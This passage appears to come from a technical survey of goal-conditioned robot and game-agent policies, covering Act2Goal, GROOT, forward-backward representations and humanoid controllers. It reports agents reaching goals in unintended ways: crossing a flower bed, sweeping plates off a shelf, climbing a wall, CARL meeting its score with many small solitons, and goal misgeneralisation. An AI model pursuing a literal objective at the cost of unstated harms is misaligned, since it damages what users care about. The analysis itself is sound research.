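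Zhou and colleagues write that the distant frames get farther apart towards the goal, but their printed formula puts them closer together. If 100 steps remain after the near part and the system uses nine distant frames, the formula puts the first frame 30 steps in and the last two 5 steps apart. Whichever spacing they used, the design helped the robot write words on a whiteboard. With it, the robot wrote unfamiliar words of seven or more letters correctly 88% of the time, while a version that predicted actions over a fixed horizon never wrote one correctly.

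The next table gives success rates in per cent on a real robot before any practice. The baseline is a version of the general robot policy π0.5 that takes goal images.

| Task | π0.5, familiar | π0.5, unfamiliar | Act2Goal, familiar | Act2Goal, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write a word | 23 | 20 | 93 | 90 |
| arrange desserts on a plate | 18 | 5 | 75 | 48 |
| insert an object | 0 | 0 | 45 | 30 |

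Act2Goal did far better on all three tasks. In simulation, it also did better on three of four tasks in unfamiliar scenes, but it was worse at moving a can, scoring 13% compared with 42% for π0.5.

The robot then practised as follows:

1. It acts towards the user's goal picture in bursts of up to 50 actions.
2. After each burst, the program takes the latest camera view and relabels it as the goal of that burst.
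3. Once it has stored enough bursts, it trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the actions for the relabelled goals.
4. It empties the store and the robot continues.

Nobody has to supply a reward, although people still reset the scene when necessary. In simulation, the success rate rose for about three rounds, to as much as eight times its original level. Training on all attempts worked best, but training on failed attempts alone also brought a clear improvement.

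The paper's abstract reports a rise from 30% to 90% on challenging unfamiliar tasks. The main text links these figures to one task, putting a drink bottle into a cup holder after training that involved inserting a metal workpiece into a hole. The robot also improved within 15 minutes at drawing an unfamiliar pattern, which the paper shows with pictures of the drawings. The 90% is impressive for the bottle task but weak evidence of how well the method would work on others.

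Like GCSL, this method imitates relabelled attempts without a critic. If the bottle ends up beside the holder, the robot learns how to put it there. That helps because putting the bottle in the holder takes a similar movement, but it would help much less if the bottle never got near the holder. A policy with a fixed reward could also keep training after deployment, but it would need some way to detect that the bottle was in the holder.

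### What a final state leaves out

These tests measure how closely the result matches the command, but a command that shows only the result leaves a lot out. Suppose a user shows a robot a picture of a carton of milk in the fridge. The picture doesn't show how to carry the carton, what to avoid on the way, or how much noise or wear the user would accept to have the job done sooner. It also can't show conditions that should hold throughout, such as the milk staying cold, because milk that spent five hours on a warm counter and then cooled down looks the same as milk that was never warm.

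*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a house in Minecraft, where a picture of the finished building does not show how to build it. The goals on Pantograph's page raise similar problems. "Get out of snow" describes an absence, but its picture has to show some particular place. "Harvest and replant" describes two events, but a replanted field looks much like one planted for the first time. The picture could contain other clues, such as crops in the player's inventory, but the agent would have to recognise them as part of the goal.

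An agent that maximises first arrival will sacrifice whatever the command leaves out if doing so saves a step. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door in ten steps by the path or in nine through a flower bed. At γ = 0.9, the path is worth 0.349 and the flower bed 0.387. The best policy under this objective crosses the flower bed every time, because arriving sooner earns more and the objective has no penalty for damaging the flowers.

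### How the goal mapping hides side effects

If the goal mapping keeps only the position of a cup, a robot can put the cup on the shelf by sweeping the plates onto the floor. The tidy kitchen and the wrecked one map to the same goal, so both count as successes. A designer could add the plates to the mapping, but would have to think of everything else the robot might damage.

Using the full state as the goal causes the opposite problem, because incidental details count too, as in the photograph of the cup. Even the full final state wouldn't show that the milk had been warm.

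CARL's first task shows how an agent can score well in an unexpected way. Cvjetko and colleagues wanted it to create solitons, but they rewarded it only for keeping the total amount of material near a target, with a penalty for each intervention. They reasoned that a self-sustaining pattern would incur the smallest penalty. This worked well for moderate targets. For high ones, CARL created several separate solitons that together met the target. The result was harmless and even interesting, but a user who wanted one large pattern would have got several small ones and a good score. The humanoid that went over the wall also reached its goal in an unexpected way, because the goal was only a position.

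### A correct test and the wrong lesson

A policy can also learn to pursue the wrong thing when the test is correct, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In a well-known example from 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a platform game. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved it, the agent could still jump over obstacles, but it often ran past the coin because it had learned to head for the end of the level.

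Goal-conditioned training should reduce this problem, because the commanded goal changes between episodes and a policy that always runs to the same place will often fail. But if two features always change together in the training goals, the policy can't learn which one the user means. STEVE-1's tendency to gather logs before building a tower is probably an example.

Such errors can be hard to detect from CARL's scores. If CARL steered towards the nearest familiar direction whenever it was given a new one, its target would be off by at most 45 degrees, and the average cosine of that error would be 0.90. Assuming its ordinary steering errors are equally likely to the left and right, multiplying by its usual score of 0.91 gives an expected score of 0.82, close to its actual score of 0.81 for familiar solitons and new directions.

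That score is therefore consistent with an agent that replaces new commands with old ones, but also with one that follows new commands less precisely. Cvjetko and colleagues conclude that CARL only partly learned to translate directions into interventions. Measuring its headings for commands in the middle of an unused quarter would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that substitutes familiar directions would be off by about 45 degrees there, while a less precise agent's headings would scatter around the correct one.

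### Sets, constraints and memory

Designers can let the user command a set of states instead of a single one, such as every state with the cup on the shelf and all the plates intact. If the policy accepts only one state at a time, a program can pick the easiest one in the set to reach. This doesn't work when chance decides which state the agent reaches, as with the dropped cup that was equally likely to land in any of 100 places. Designers then have to train the policy on the set itself.

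A constraint limits what may happen on the way to the goal. Suppose a quick method takes three steps and breaks a plate 5% of the time, while a careful one takes ten steps and breaks a plate 0.1% of the time. At γ = 0.9, their first-arrival values are 0.729 and 0.349. A 1% limit on breakages rules out the quick method whatever its value. An undiscounted penalty for each broken plate would make the careful method score higher only if the penalty were above about 7.8, so somebody would have to decide how much speed an unbroken plate is worth.

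The limit is easier to state but hard to check, because a policy that breaks a plate in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of breaking none in 100 trials. Training also requires a way to detect a broken plate and enough experience to estimate how often it happens.

If the state records only the current temperature, neither a set nor a constraint helps with the warm milk. A designer can add memory to the state, such as the highest temperature the milk has reached, so that "in the fridge and never above 8 degrees" describes a final state. But the designer has to add this memory before training, so a user can't later set a goal that depends on something the state doesn't record. Cvjetko and colleagues define goals broadly enough to include the whole trajectory and the effort spent.

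### Commanding with a video: GROOT

Cai and colleagues let the user supply a video of someone doing the task. Their agent, GROOT, learns from clips cut from longer gameplay recordings. A video encoder compresses each clip into a set of goal vectors, and a policy learns to imitate the player's actions given those vectors and the frames so far. If a video has no recorded actions, another network estimates them.

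The vectors might simply memorise the clip, so training also penalises

D_KL(q(g | whole clip) ‖ p(g | clip so far)).

This penalty measures how much the goal inferred from the whole clip differs from what the earlier frames suggest. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a player with an axe stands in front of a tree, and players in the recordings either chop the tree or walk round it. The goal vectors need to encode which of the two this player will do, but not what the tree looks like. With the penalty, GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as without it.

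Ten players judged pairs of videos from different agents on 30 tasks. GROOT's rating was 150 points above the best earlier agent's, which corresponds to winning 70% of comparisons between the two, though human players rated higher. The command clips came from a different kind of landscape, so GROOT couldn't just repeat the recorded movements. It did especially well on tasks defined by a process, such as digging down three blocks and then covering the hole. Cai and colleagues also joined a clip of chopping trees to one of hunting animals, and report that GROOT could use the result as a combined goal.

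Videos solve part of the problem because they show a method as well as a result. But they don't show which parts of the method matter, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a video can be ambiguous. If the person in the video walks round a flower bed, the agent can't tell whether the flowers were the reason. Videos also contain no prohibitions, so a video of someone who breaks no plates doesn't show how bad it would be to break one.

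### A new reward after training

Forward-backward representations let the user command a policy with a reward function that the policy has never trained on. They predict M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of future visits to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The value of taking action a in state s under any reward r is the sum of M(s, a, s′) × r(s′) over all states s′, so an agent that knows M can compute this value for a new reward without further experience.

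There are too many states to store M in a table. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes how two networks approximate it. The forward embedding F covers the current state and action, and the backward embedding B covers the state the agent might visit:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in a reference collection of states, and z is the command, a list of numbers that the policy also receives. Contrastive RL uses a dot product too, but its dot product estimates the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Here the dot product estimates the ratio itself, up to a constant factor. Without the logarithm, the program can add up the rewards before it knows where the agent is:

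Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z_r,

where z_r = E[B(s) r(s)], averaged over states drawn from ρ. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) gives this formula for the command. To compute it, the program takes a sample of stored states, calculates the new reward for each, multiplies each reward by B and averages the results.

Training teaches the policy to choose, for any command z, the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When the user sets z to z_r, that product is the action's value under the new reward, so the policy maximises a reward it has never received. For a single goal state g, the command is B(g). Training uses bootstrapping, so errors can build up over long horizons, as they do in other bootstrapped critics.

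Because the formula is a sum, the user can combine commands. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in three steps by crossing a wet tile on the second step, or in five steps by going around it. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the goal. At γ = 0.9, and with no discount on the first step's reward, the short route is worth 8.1 and the detour 6.56. A penalty of c for entering the wet tile lowers the short route's value by 0.9c, so the detour is worth more if c is above about 1.7. If all states are equally common in the collection, the user can set a penalty of 2 by sending the command B(goal) − 2B(wet tile). Only the direction of this vector matters, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy.

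A reward like this can express what a goal state can't, but someone has to write it by hand again. A penalty of 1, for example, would be too small to keep the robot off the wet tile. Such mistakes are at least quicker to correct, because a new command takes one calculation and no training. The method also can't follow every reward. The command has a fixed number of entries, and if two rewards produce the same z_r, the policy behaves the same way for both.

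### Humanoids that accept rewards

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) applied the method to a humanoid body. Earlier methods of this kind worked in simple environments but struggled with complex, unstable bodies, because an agent that explores without guidance rarely does anything useful. The paper's method, FB-CPR, therefore steers training towards recorded behaviour, and the recordings don't need to include actions or labels. According to the survey, a discriminator network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the recordings, which lets the policy learn movements that resemble them.

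The resulting model could copy a motion, reach a pose or pursue a new reward without further training. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* adds that the model runs in real time and moves naturally. One policy can therefore accept three kinds of command, whereas most of the policies described so far accept only one.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) is designed for real humanoid robots and accepts the same three kinds of command. During training it uses a full, 463-number description of the body, including its height, pose, rotation and velocities, some of which a real robot can't observe directly. When a command doesn't work well enough, a program can try different values of z and keep the better ones. This search changes only the command and leaves the network's weights fixed, unlike Act2Goal's practice, which adapts the policy to the goal.

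*Latent Jacobian Steer* tries to make pretrained humanoid controllers perform tasks that involve contact with objects, and it identifies two limits of commanding by reward. In the controller it uses, B receives only the robot's own joints and body, so B's input acts as a goal mapping that leaves out everything else. A reward for opening a door can't become a command, because B's input doesn't indicate whether the door is open. The user could reward the robot for moving its hand to where the handle should be, but the robot would get the same reward if the door stayed shut.

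The other limit is that one command covers the whole task. Opening a door means turning the handle and then pulling, and no single z describes that order. A person or another program could switch commands between the two steps, as people did with CARL, but would have to notice when the handle had turned.

### Following commands and doing what the user meant

A robot can follow every command without ever doing what the user meant. For example, it might put a cup anywhere on the shelf that the user chooses, but sweep the plates off each time. A machine that accepts no commands may still do exactly what its owner wants, such as always putting cups away carefully.

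Better goal reaching doesn't close this gap and can widen it. The 256-layer humanoid could climb over a wall that its user wanted it to walk round, which the 4-layer one could not do. Researchers therefore need separate tests for steerability and for whether the policy does what the user meant. To test steerability, they can keep the scene the same and change the command. To test whether the policy does what the user meant, they can keep the command the same and add something not mentioned in it, such as a stack of plates at the edge of the shelf, and count how many are left unbroken.
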